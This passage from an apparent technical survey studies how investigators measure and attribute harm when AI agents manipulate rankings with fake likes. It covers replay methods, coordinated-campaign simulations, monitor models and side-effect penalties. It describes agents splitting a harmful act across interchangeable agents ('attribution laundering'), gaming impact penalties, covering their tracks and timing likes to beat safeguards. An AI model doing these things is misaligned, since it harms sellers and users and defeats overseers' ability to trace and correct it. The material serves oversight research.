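where $R_i$ is the order that visitor $x_i$ saw and $y_i$ is the result, such as a click on A. The real system chose that order with probability $\pi_0$, and the alternative system would have chosen it with probability $\pi$.

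The formula works only if the real system sometimes showed each order that the alternative would show. Many large platforms always show the order with the highest scores, so they don't meet this condition. Tanaka and colleagues give an example with three items and six possible orders. The real system always shows the same order, which the alternative would show 10% of the time. The formula counts the results from that 10% and in effect treats the other 90% as worth nothing, so it underestimates the alternative.

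Their remedy is to use the probability of a click instead of the probability of an order, because people may click on any item in a list even when its order is fixed. But this requires a good estimate of how click probabilities would change under the other order, which brings back the problem of the click model. It also assumes that what people do after clicking doesn't depend on the other items in the list.

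*Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with advertising systems that logged no probabilities. It assumes that people respond the same way to a given item in a given context, whichever ranking selected it. This assumption would be wrong if the agent's likes changed the count displayed beside the item.

Even with good logs, the estimate can be imprecise. In the example, B was first on only 100 pages, so a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 100 to 300 clicks.

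A more serious limit is that reweighting estimates what would have happened on individual pages, given the data stored at the time, while the missing history is a sequence in which each ranking affects the next. If the platform draws a new order once an hour, the chance of B coming first ten times in a row is one in ten billion. An investigator therefore still needs a model of how the ranking would have developed.

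### Comparing similar items before and after

An investigator without a random group can compare A's change with the change in similar items. B is a bad choice because it lost the clicks that A gained. If an unrelated item C on another page kept the same number of clicks throughout, comparing A with C would give the right answer of 200.

Good comparison items are hard to find because the most similar ones are often direct competitors. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off. Excluding every item the action might have affected leaves few comparable ones, but excluding too few leaves affected items in the comparison.

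If the direction of the contamination is known, the estimate can still serve as a bound. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) mentions several studies in which researchers interpreted their results as lower bounds for this reason. On the video platform, the comparison group probably moved in the same direction as the boosted group, so the estimate is too low. B moved in the opposite direction from A, so a comparison with B gives an upper bound.

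The comparison of Amazon products around the March 2020 review purge shows how much such a study has to assume. He and colleagues list four conditions and check each of them:

- Amazon did not choose which products to hit. The deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers and not on particular products.
- The purge worked, as the review counts described earlier suggest.
- Sellers in both groups behaved alike. Neither of the matched groups significantly changed its prices, coupons or advertising.
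- Sales were moving in parallel beforehand. The earlier differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

They also repeated the analysis with a false purge date, four weeks before or after the real one, and the difference in sales disappeared.

None of the four conditions rules out spillover. The study measures sales by Amazon's sales rank, where one product can rise only if it passes another. If products with surviving fake reviews took customers from products that lost theirs in the purge, the comparison would overstate the effect. This was probably a small problem because the products came from many categories, but it would be a large one for two items competing for a single slot.

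### Simulating the same history twice

A platform that has saved its earlier state can rerun from that state with and without the likes. The run without them is a *matched baseline* if the two runs are otherwise identical. Starting both from the same random seed often doesn't guarantee this. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why.

Software usually takes random numbers from one long sequence. If adding a like uses up one number, perhaps to decide whether to send a notification, the number meant for visitor 500 goes to visitor 499. Every later visitor also gets a different number, so the runs with and without the like differ by much more than the like itself.

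Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "visitor 500, third page". The visitor then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened earlier. To check the software, an investigator can add to one run a dummy "like" that doesn't affect the ranking. If the two runs differ, something is misaligned, although identical results don't prove that everything is aligned.

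Good matching also saves work. Suppose the results with and without the action both have variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation is $\rho$. The formula that Buffalo and colleagues use then gives the average difference over $M$ pairs of runs a variance of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{M}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, an investigator needs only a tenth as many runs as with unmatched pairs, whose correlation is zero.

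Matching removes irrelevant chance but doesn't make the simulation realistic. Some events also have no counterpart in the other run. For example, a visitor who came only because a friend had seen A at the top would not appear there.

### CoSimRec

Li and colleagues use matched baselines in CoSimRec, a simulation of campaigns by coordinated accounts. The main experiments have 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, of which the campaign promotes 40. The users' histories come from public datasets on news (MIND), films (MovieLens) and music (LastFM).

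Each run has 30 steps. In each step, the coordinated accounts interact with the promoted items, the recommender updates, and every ordinary user receives a list of ten items. The simulation then draws these users' clicks, likes, comments and shares from set probabilities, and the recommender updates again. The researchers ran the main experiments with ten seeds and paired each campaign run with one that had the same seed, users and items but no campaign.

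The main measure is the share of all places in ordinary users' lists that promoted items occupy. The researchers subtract the share in the matched run and call the difference the lift. A lift of 0.10 means an average of one extra promoted item per list of ten.

| Dataset | Random recommendations | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, personal match and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
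| Films | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| Music | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.394 |

Under random recommendations, interactions can't affect what people see, and the lift was close to zero. The lift was positive in all six other cases. In the most extreme case, the campaign took nearly five extra places in every list of ten.

These figures come from a campaign in which accounts concentrated on shared targets within short periods. Another campaign, which spread its activity at random, had less effect, but it also made only 552 interactions, compared with 1,120 in the first. Although each campaign has its own matched baseline, comparing the two can't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of volume.

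A separate test of a more complex recommender suggests a threshold like the one in the two-item example. Fake profiles had essentially no effect until there were about 20% as many of them as real profiles, and at 25% the lift was about 0.035. Li and colleagues warn that this threshold may be specific to their setup.

They also tested changes to the ranking that might limit a campaign:

- Penalising items whose activity came in synchronised bursts reduced exposure in all six settings. The test assumed perfect detection of such bursts, and real fans or protesters can also act together.
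- Penalising all popular items gave inconsistent results, since it also affected honestly popular ones.
- Making lists more varied, or penalising near-duplicates, did not help on average and sometimes increased exposure.
- Penalising items with low credibility removed over 98% of the exposure in some cases. But the simulation gave the software information about which items the campaign was promoting, which no real platform would have.

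The simulated users are not calibrated to real people. Replacing the click rule for news with one fitted to real clicks raised the lift from 0.085 to 0.102. Even the fitted rule predicted real clicks only moderately well.

The coordinated accounts in CoSimRec are active in all 30 steps, and their interactions are never removed in the runs described. CoSimRec therefore measures a campaign's effect while the campaign is still running. To test whether that effect persists, researchers could delete the coordinated interactions after step 10 and compare the remaining 20 steps with the matched baseline.

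### Reporting the result

Investigators should report an estimate with its time limit and click model. In the two-item example, they might report that A gained between 0 and 200 clicks in ten hours, depending on how strongly position drives clicks. If the log shows that A got 40 clicks an hour from the lower slot, they could report a gain of 200.

A confidence interval usually covers only some of the uncertainty. For music ranked by popularity, CoSimRec's interval of 0.456 to 0.486 reflects how much the result varies between seeds. Running more seeds would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the simulated users more realistic, so investigators should separately show how the answer changes under other plausible click models.

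Averages can also mislead when a brief action usually does nothing. Suppose the likes make no difference in 900 of 1,000 pairs of runs and give A 200 extra clicks in the other 100. The average effect is 20 clicks, but no pair differed by that amount, so it is better to describe the effect as a 10% chance of gaining 200 clicks.

The report should also keep four kinds of outcome apart:

| Outcome | In the two-item example | Evidence needed |
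|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A had the top slot for ten hours | The exposure log and an estimate of the ranking without the likes |
| Engagement | A got 200 extra clicks | Click records and a click model |
| Belief | Visitors thought better of A | Surveys or an experiment |
| Harm | B's seller lost sales, or visitors bought something worse | Sales records, and an estimate of what visitors would otherwise have bought |

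Evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. Li and colleagues say their exposure measure does not show persuasion or harm. People watched more at night on the video platform, but Luo and colleagues leave open whether viewers were worse off. One-star reviews later rose, which He and colleagues treat as a sign that buyers felt deceived, though they acknowledge that people leave ratings for many reasons.

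The total can also hide who gained and who lost. In the two-item example, visitors make 1,000 clicks in ten hours with or without the likes, so a platform that monitored only total engagement would see no effect. But B's seller has lost 200 clicks, or ten sales if one click in 20 leads to a sale. Whether the visitors lost anything depends on which item was better for them, and the click data don't show that.

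## Which agent, and which step, caused the harm?

An investigator who knows how much an agent's likes changed a ranking still needs to find out why the agent added them. Suppose a seller tells an agent to increase sales of item A. The agent checks A's sales, reads a web page that recommends adding likes and soon removing them, decides to try this, adds ten likes and removes them an hour later. To prevent a repeat, the investigator needs to know whether the seller's instruction, the web page or the agent's own decision led to the likes. If several agents took part, the investigator also needs to know which of them contributed to the harm.

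The most direct test is to restore the agent to an earlier point, change one thing and let it continue. Researchers have done this in closed test environments, but a live platform also contains people, who can't be restored to an earlier point.

### Why isn't the transcript enough?

An agent's transcript lists its instructions, reasoning, actions and tool replies in order. Someone who sees that the agent read the web page and then added likes may conclude that the page prompted the likes, but the agent might have added them anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

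They ran into this problem when they studied how harmful instructions reach agents. In a public collection of test attacks, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived in replies from online services, but 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify used that route. After adjusting for the kinds of attack and harm, they estimated that the odds of success for attacks in online replies were 1.15 times those for attacks stored locally, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show that either route is more dangerous.

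Two incidents with different causes can leave identical records. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) simulated accidents among robots. In one version, either of two commands was enough to cause the accident. In another, something blocked the second command before it had any effect. The two records were identical, so any method that used only the record gave the same answer for both and got one wrong.

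Du and Chen also asked a language model to explain simulated accidents that no one had caused. It named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed it to answer "none". The main model they used dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

A high score on a test of such explanations may also be weak evidence that they are right. Many tests compare a model's answer with the step that a human or another model labelled as decisive. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step would be correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests of this kind.

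Transcripts are more useful for finding where a piece of information came from. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions such as which policy an action followed, or where the agent got a reservation number. Their system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model they tried. An investigator might use a similar search to trace the likes back to the web page, then test the page as a possible cause.

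### Replaying one step

ReplayRCA tests whether a model can find a mistake in a failed run and repair it with one action. It scores each answer by replay:

1. The software restores the environment to its exact state before the step the model chose.
2. It carries out the model's replacement action instead of the agent's original one.
3. The same agent continues on its own, five times.
4. As a control, the software restores the same state, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue another five times.

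The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate in the control. The control is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a control, a useless correction would have been credited with those successes.

The agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they handled refunds, product recalls and stock. In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Most of the models replaced the email at step 43. With the best replacements, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the control, for a score of +80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42. The agent then succeeded in none of the five continuations, compared with three of five in the control,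 for a score of −60.

The full test used 62 systematic failures, in which the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the same task and rarely recovered by itself. Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the agent's success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). The lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3 points. But none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the test does not reliably rank the models. Anthropic's models were also run below their highest reasoning setting, and one of them scored 15.2 points higher at the highest setting.

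No model repaired five of the failures. Some failures combine several mistakes, which one action can't correct.

Always choosing the last step worked much worse here than on tests with labels. When Canale and Soulis restricted OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to changing only the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

They also tested whether models could prevent failures as they happened. A supervising model saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect, and could replace one action per run. It did not know whether the run would fail. Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failures:

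| Model | Improvement when explaining afterwards | Improvement when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 points | 45.5 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 points | 35.5 points |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's two scores differed significantly. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it identified as the mistake when shown the whole run. A model that explains past incidents well may therefore be a poor choice for preventing new ones, although this result comes from one model.

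All the runs took place in one simulated shop, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The agents made honest mistakes, and Canale and Soulis did not test whether replay works as well against an agent that hides what it is doing.

### Which step led to the action?

Fixing a run doesn't always show where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would fix the run. Similarly, blocking the likes for item A would prevent the manipulation without showing why the agent chose it.

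Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the decision that led to an action. The software returns to a step, lets the same model choose again and runs the agent forward many times. If the harm becomes less common, the original choice at that step may have contributed to it.

Restarting the agent from an early step gives results that are hard to interpret, because the agent also makes every later choice again. Suppose that at step 3 the agent considers using brief likes and, in half of its runs, decides to use them. Restarting from step 1, where it only looked up A's sales, also makes it go through the step 3 decision again. The likes then disappear from half the new runs, so step 1 looks as important as step 3. Restarting from step 4, after the decision, doesn't change whether the agent uses the likes.

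Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome, which here is step 3. An investigator can test whether the web page influenced that decision by restoring the state just after the agent opened the page, replacing the page with a version that doesn't mention likes, and seeing how often the agent still adds them.

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong, as in one of Shah's tests. The expected total effect of 0.91 in that test implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time when repeated, because both would then go wrong 9% of the time. If the second step stays wrong, repeating the first lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. If the software is already repeating the second step, repeating the first lowers the chance from 30% to 9%, an effect of 0.21.

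The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages these effects over every order in which one could repeat the steps. Here the average is 0.455 for each step, or 0.91 in total. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps.

Shah validated the method only on small synthetic models with known answers. These results show that the calculation works, but they don't show that the method finds the right step in a real agent's run. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects. A replay that called a live platform's "like" tool hundreds of times would manipulate the ranking again.

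### Is the restored state really the same?

A replay can mislead if the restored state differs from the original and nobody notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random. They restored each one and checked that its hash matched the saved state's. A fixed script chose the actions, so any difference had to come from the environment.

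The restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed. The saved state did not include the run's position in its stream of random numbers. If the original run had used 300 numbers before the save, the restored run started again from the first number instead of continuing with number 301. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, all 24 restored runs matched the originals at both failure rates.

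An investigator needs to compare a restored run with the original. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the error, because five copies of each state all started from the same wrong position and always agreed.

The final result was also the same in every run, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. On a platform, a delay from one failed call could matter more. If the original run removed a like just before the ranking refreshed, the delay might keep that like in place until the refresh.

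To replay a run exactly, investigators therefore need a record of the environment's full state, including the position in every stream of random numbers, as well as the model versions, seeds and tool replies discussed earlier. The record must also include part of the original run after the saved point, so that they can check an unchanged replay against it.

Numbering random draws by event, as Buffalo and colleagues propose for simulations, would remove the need to store positions in a stream.

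The model itself can also behave differently during a replay. Du and Chen run exact replays one at a time because handling several requests at once changes the order of some calculations, and therefore their rounding. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by an outside company, and none of four repeated calls gave the same answer, while all 34 did on a server they controlled. The samples are small, but an investigator who depends on a hosted model may have to compare success rates over many continuations, as ReplayRCA does.

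### What if either of two agents was enough?

In the first two-item example, A starts with 100 points and B with 105. Suppose two agents each add ten likes to A. Removing either agent's likes still leaves A with 110 points and the top slot, so neither agent appears to make a difference in a test that removes one at a time.

Sardianos and colleagues, whose HANSARD design records agents from outside their control, call the deliberate use of this gap *attribution laundering*. Someone spreads a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that no single agent is necessary. To detect it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing each one separately:

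$$\rho = \frac{v(\text{all}) - \sum_a v(a)}{v(\text{all})}$$

Here $v(a)$ is the reduction in the probability of harm when a replay leaves out agent $a$, and $v(\text{all})$ is the reduction when it leaves out every agent. They call $\rho$ the synergy residual. If the harm is that A takes the top slot, three simple cases give:

| What the agents do | Effect of removing agent 1 | Effect of removing agent 2 | Effect of removing both | Residual |
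|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds ten likes, and either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 |
| Each adds three likes, and A needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1 − 2) / 1 = −1 |
| Only agent 1 adds likes, and it adds ten | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |

A residual near 1 means that the agents caused the harm together although no single one was necessary, but it doesn't show that they planned it. A thousand honest fans who each add one like would also give a residual of 1 if A could have reached the top with any one of them missing. Engineers often add backup agents so that a system keeps working when one fails, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that this redundancy looks the same by this measure.

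A residual of 0 can also hide redundancy. Suppose an inside agent turns off a filter that would have blocked fake likes, and two outside agents each add ten fake likes. Removing the inside agent prevents the harm, but removing only one of the outside agents doesn't. The individual effects sum to 1, so the residual is 0, the same as when one agent acts alone. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in such mixed cases or established what value should cause concern. An investigator should therefore report the individual and joint effects along with the residual.

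### Holding some events fixed

Removing one agent from a replay can also mislead when another would take over. Suppose agent 1 adds ten likes. Agent 2 checks the ranking, sees A on top and does nothing, but would otherwise have added ten likes itself. If a replay leaves out agent 1, agent 2 steps in and A still reaches the top. Agent 1 seems to have made no difference, although it added all the likes in the original run.

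Halpern (2015) discusses a similar puzzle in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her.

Halpern's definition of *actual causation* lets an investigator hold other events fixed as they happened. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, agent 1 is a cause if we hold agent 2's inaction fixed. HANSARD would run this test by replay, holding the chosen events at their recorded values. The record must therefore show that agent 2 did nothing, which a log of completed actions may omit.

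This doesn't separate two agents that both acted. If both added ten likes, A stays on top whatever one agent does, as long as the other's likes are held fixed. Under Halpern's definition, the two actions together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Du and Chen give each agent a grade of one half in such cases. But when both agents are necessary, each gets a grade of 1, so a court could not use the grades as shares to divide damages.

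The answer also depends on how an investigator describes the events. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start. If the description includes only the lightning, the match and the fire, then the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If it also distinguishes whether both started the fire or only one did, each is a cause by itself. Two investigators with the same complete log could therefore disagree about which agent caused the harm. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any one definition of causation is correct.

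Halpern's definition also assumes that causes don't run in a circle, as they do in a feedback loop. An investigator can avoid the circle by giving each event a time. For example, A's position at 10:00 affects its clicks by 11:00, which affect its position at 11:00.

### People cannot be rerun

These replays take place entirely in software, so ReplayRCA can return its shop to the moment before a refund because no real customer has received the money. A live platform can't be reset this way, because visitors have already seen A in the top slot, and some have bought it or told friends about it. Other sellers may also have cut their prices in response.

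This also limits how far an investigator can replay the agent. Suppose the original agent added likes, checked the ranking a minute later and saw A in first place. If the replay leaves out the likes, the agent may still check the ranking, but the recorded reply describes a page that the likes had changed, so the investigator has to calculate a new reply from the platform's saved state. If visitors would have had time to react by then, the calculation also needs a model of their behaviour.

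An investigator can still replay the steps that led to the likes and separately estimate how the likes affected visitors. Suppose the agent adds no likes in 80% of the runs in which it makes the decision again, and the likes gave A between 0 and 200 extra clicks, depending on the click model. The decision then accounts for between 0 and 160 clicks on average. More replays of the agent would hardly narrow that range.

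If the audience consists of AI agents, as on Moltbook, an investigator could in principle rerun those agents too. But this would require the saved states of agents belonging to thousands of people, some of whom may have intervened themselves.

### From cause to responsibility

An agent can cause harm without doing anything wrong. Suppose agent 1 posts an honest price update for item A every morning, and someone programs agent 2 to add fake likes only after it sees that update. Without the update there would have been no likes, so a replay would correctly identify agent 1 as a cause. Du and Chen show that an attacker can implicate an innocent agent this way, and that no improvement to the log can prevent it.

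They therefore ask four questions from the law of negligence: whether the agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether breaking it made a difference, and what harm followed. Agent 1 caused the likes but broke no duty. An agent can also break a rule without affecting the outcome, for example by adding a like that the ranking never counts.

Who is at fault depends heavily on the standard of conduct applied. When Du and Chen changed only that standard and kept the causal facts the same, their verdict changed in 69.8% of cases. An investigator who blames an agent should therefore state which rule it broke.

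Sardianos and colleagues also require stronger evidence for blame than for causation. In their scheme, a plausible account based on a transcript can only suggest what to investigate. A sealed, complete record can support a description of what happened, but a claim about causation also needs a replay. Naming the person or company responsible needs records from independent organisations as well.

Courts have their own tests. In British and American law, they usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes several rules that would matter here:

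- If two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm, both are liable. Two sellers whose agents each added enough fake likes could not escape liability by blaming each other.
- Failures to act are different. Suppose two reviewers both had to object to stop an inside agent, and neither did. Courts would usually hold neither liable, because one objection would have changed nothing.
- A later act by someone else can break the connection, but that person must, among other conditions, have acted voluntarily and with serious fault. Visitors who innocently clicked on A would not meet this test.

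These rules apply to people and companies, so a court must still connect the agent's action to one of them. California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present other evidence about causation, such as a replay showing that the likes made no difference. The governor signed the law in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

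Claimants may not always need a replay under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. They must normally prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and can ask a court for access to the manufacturer's evidence, according to the European Parliament's summary. But if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, courts must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt these rules, which will cover products that enter the market or come into use after that date, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026).

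The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so B's seller could not use it to recover lost sales. A separate EU proposal on AI liability would have let courts presume causation in some other cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

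## What can overseers do before, during and after the action?

Approval rules for AI agents often cover only actions that the agent can't undo. In ReplayRCA's live test, for example, the supervising model saw refunds and other irreversible actions before they took effect. An agent can undo a like or a settings change in a second, so these rules don't require approval for either.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, has a similar exemption in its definition of a side effect. An action counts only if it changes something outside the agent, such as a database or a ledger, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse that change by itself. An agent can remove a like after an hour, but it can't undo the like's effect on the order of the items. The definition therefore counts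 the like as a side effect only if the contract lists the ranking as something to protect.

### Judging an action by its consequences

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that developers should describe an undo by its consequences as well as by its command. Reverting a file, for example, doesn't withdraw a software release that already contains the changed version. They sort effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible ones.

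Suppose an inside agent plans to switch on a spam filter at 10:00 and switch it off again at 11:00. The command is reversible, but its consequences fall into all four classes:

| Consequence | Class | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The setting has a new value | Reversible | Switch it back |
| The filter stores spam labels for an hour | Reversible, if the labels carry a version number | Delete them and label the posts again |
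| A model will train on that hour's clicks at midnight | Pausable | Hold the training run until someone has checked the data |
| Wrongly hidden posts lose views | Compensable | Show them more later |
| Readers miss a post about an event at 10:30 | Irreversible | Nothing, once the event is over |

Given the last row, an overseer would want to see the change before 10:00. A trial run avoids most of the trouble. The filter labels posts for an hour while the ranking ignores the labels, and a reviewer then checks which posts the filter would have hidden.

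An effect can also move from one class to another over time. In the first two-item example, removing the likes restores the original order only if it happens within 15 minutes. A change stops being reversible once something else has made lasting use of it. For a stored list, that may happen at the next refresh, and for a model, at the next training run. Approval could depend on how long a change will stand and what will read it in that time.

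Public documents about AI agents rarely explain clearly how to stop an agent or recover from its mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents, 46 of them research papers. Forty of the 63 clearly described the tools an agent could use, but only six made clear where someone could stop it before a consequential action, and only two clearly described how to recover from a mistake. One person did most of the classification, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

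Agents also need to know what their tools do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding that leading agents repeated a command in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. If the command flips a setting, an accidental repeat reverses the change. Giving each request an identifier cut repeats from 28% to 4%, because the service could ignore duplicates. A tool's description could also warn that removing a like doesn't restore the ranking.

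### Changing how the ranking counts signals

Nobody can approve 50 million likes a day one by one, so much of the protection against outside agents has to be in the ranking system.

The simplest safeguard is to check that a signal still exists when the system uses it. This would have stopped Twitter's trends list from counting deleted posts. A platform that stores finished lists could also discard a list when someone withdraws one of its inputs. But the check doesn't help in the two-item example, because the ranking already drops the likes as soon as the agent removes them, and the clicks keep A on top.

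A waiting period does help. Suppose a like counts only once it has been in place for more than an hour, while clicks still count immediately. The agent removes its ten likes after an hour, so they never count. B keeps the top slot and finishes the ten hours with 705 points to A's 500.

Leaving the same ten likes up for longer wouldn't work either, because after an hour B leads by 165 points to 140. The agent would need 26 likes to put A on top, and would then have to leave them in place for another 75 minutes before A could hold the slot without them.

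The wait reduces the effect of honest likes just as much. If ten real fans like A at the start and never change their minds, A would normally go straight to the top and gain 200 extra clicks over ten hours. With the wait, their likes also count too late to produce that gain. Early likes matter most for a new item with few clicks, and an hour may be much of a news story's useful life.

Another remedy is to count clicks relative to what a slot normally attracts. If the top slot draws 1.5 times as many clicks as the lower one, 60 clicks there count as 40 points. Being on top then gives A no advantage over B, and B returns to first place when the agent removes the likes.

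| Ranking rule | Extra clicks for A from ten likes removed after an hour | Extra clicks for A from ten honest likes that stay |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 200 | 200 |
| Check that each like still exists | 200 | 200 |
| Likes count only after an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks adjusted for position | 20 | 200 |

The adjustment looks best in this table, but it depends on knowing how much the top slot increases clicks. If the platform thinks the top slot draws only 1.2 times as many clicks, A's 60 clicks count as 50 points. A then gains 10 points an hour on B, enough to keep the top slot after the likes are gone.

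Limits on activity should count actions that the account later undoes. Ten accounts that each like an item for an hour and then move on to the next could promote 24 items a day, even though each account has only one like at a time. A limit of five new likes a day would reduce this to five items, but the average user in the earlier storage example adds five a day. A limit on how often an account can like the same item would inconvenience far fewer people. It would also have stopped the Twitter accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked one post. An operator with many accounts can get around limits on individual accounts. CoSimRec included a penalty on coordinated bursts, but it assumed perfect detection.

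Faster decay only makes it easier for chance to reverse the order. Suppose visitors make 100 independent clicks an hour and the platform updates the order hourly. If scores lose half their value each hour, A's lead settles at about 40 points, and chance would overturn it less than once in six months on average. If only the last hour's clicks count, B would regain the top slot after two or three days on average, but a leader that had earned the top slot fairly would lose it just as often.

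### Training agents to avoid side effects

Developers can also train an agent to avoid unnecessary changes to its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

The first term, $r$, rewards progress on the task. The second measures how far the new state $s_{t+1}$ is from a comparison state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

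If the state includes only the agent's own likes and settings, the brief likes cost nothing. The agent has no likes in place at the start and none at the end, so a comparison of the two finds no difference. The state therefore has to include the ranking, and the developer has to choose what to compare it with:

- **The starting state.** This penalises changes that the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person couldn't eat it.
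- **The state if the agent had never acted.** This can reward an agent for undoing its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken without the agent.
- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this comparison, called stepwise inaction, to remove the reward for putting the vase back.

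The two-item example applies these choices to a quick correction and a harmful delay. The table gives the difference in A's clicks over ten hours. For stepwise inaction, the figure is the sum of the predicted effects of adding the likes and of removing them, each calculated as if the agent did nothing more.

| | Likes removed after 10 minutes | Likes removed after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect on A's clicks | 3 | 200 |
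| Penalty compared with the agent's own likes at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty compared with the platform's starting state | 403 | 600 |
| Penalty compared with never having acted | 3 | 200 |
| Penalty under stepwise inaction | 397 | 200 |

Stepwise inaction penalizes the quick correction almost twice as heavily as the harmful delay. Adding the likes incurs a penalty of 200 in both cases, because they would keep A on top if the agent did nothing more. Removing them after ten minutes changes future clicks by another 197, so the agent incurs a second penalty for preventing the harm. Removing them after an hour changes no clicks and adds no penalty. Counting only harm to B would bring both totals to 200, but the agent would still get no credit for correcting itself quickly.

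Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same problem with an agent that opens a door on its way to the shops. If the agent left the door open, the wind would break a vase. Stepwise inaction penalises the agent for opening the door even if it then closes it. They consider the problem unsolved because a good penalty must allow this kind of undoing but discourage the kind in which an agent "covers up its tracks".

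Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted gives the right figures here, but nobody observed that alternative history. This comparison could also encourage an agent to promote A, collect its reward and then add fake likes to B to restore the order.

#### What should the penalty measure?

Krakovna and colleagues don't count clicks. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

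$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

$R(x;y)$ is high if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ quickly, and zero if it can't get there at all. Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* instead asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

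$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Both measures work poorly for brief likes because they depend on what the agent could still do. An agent that left A on top could put B back on top by adding likes to B, so it has lost little ability to reach either order, even though B's seller still loses the clicks.

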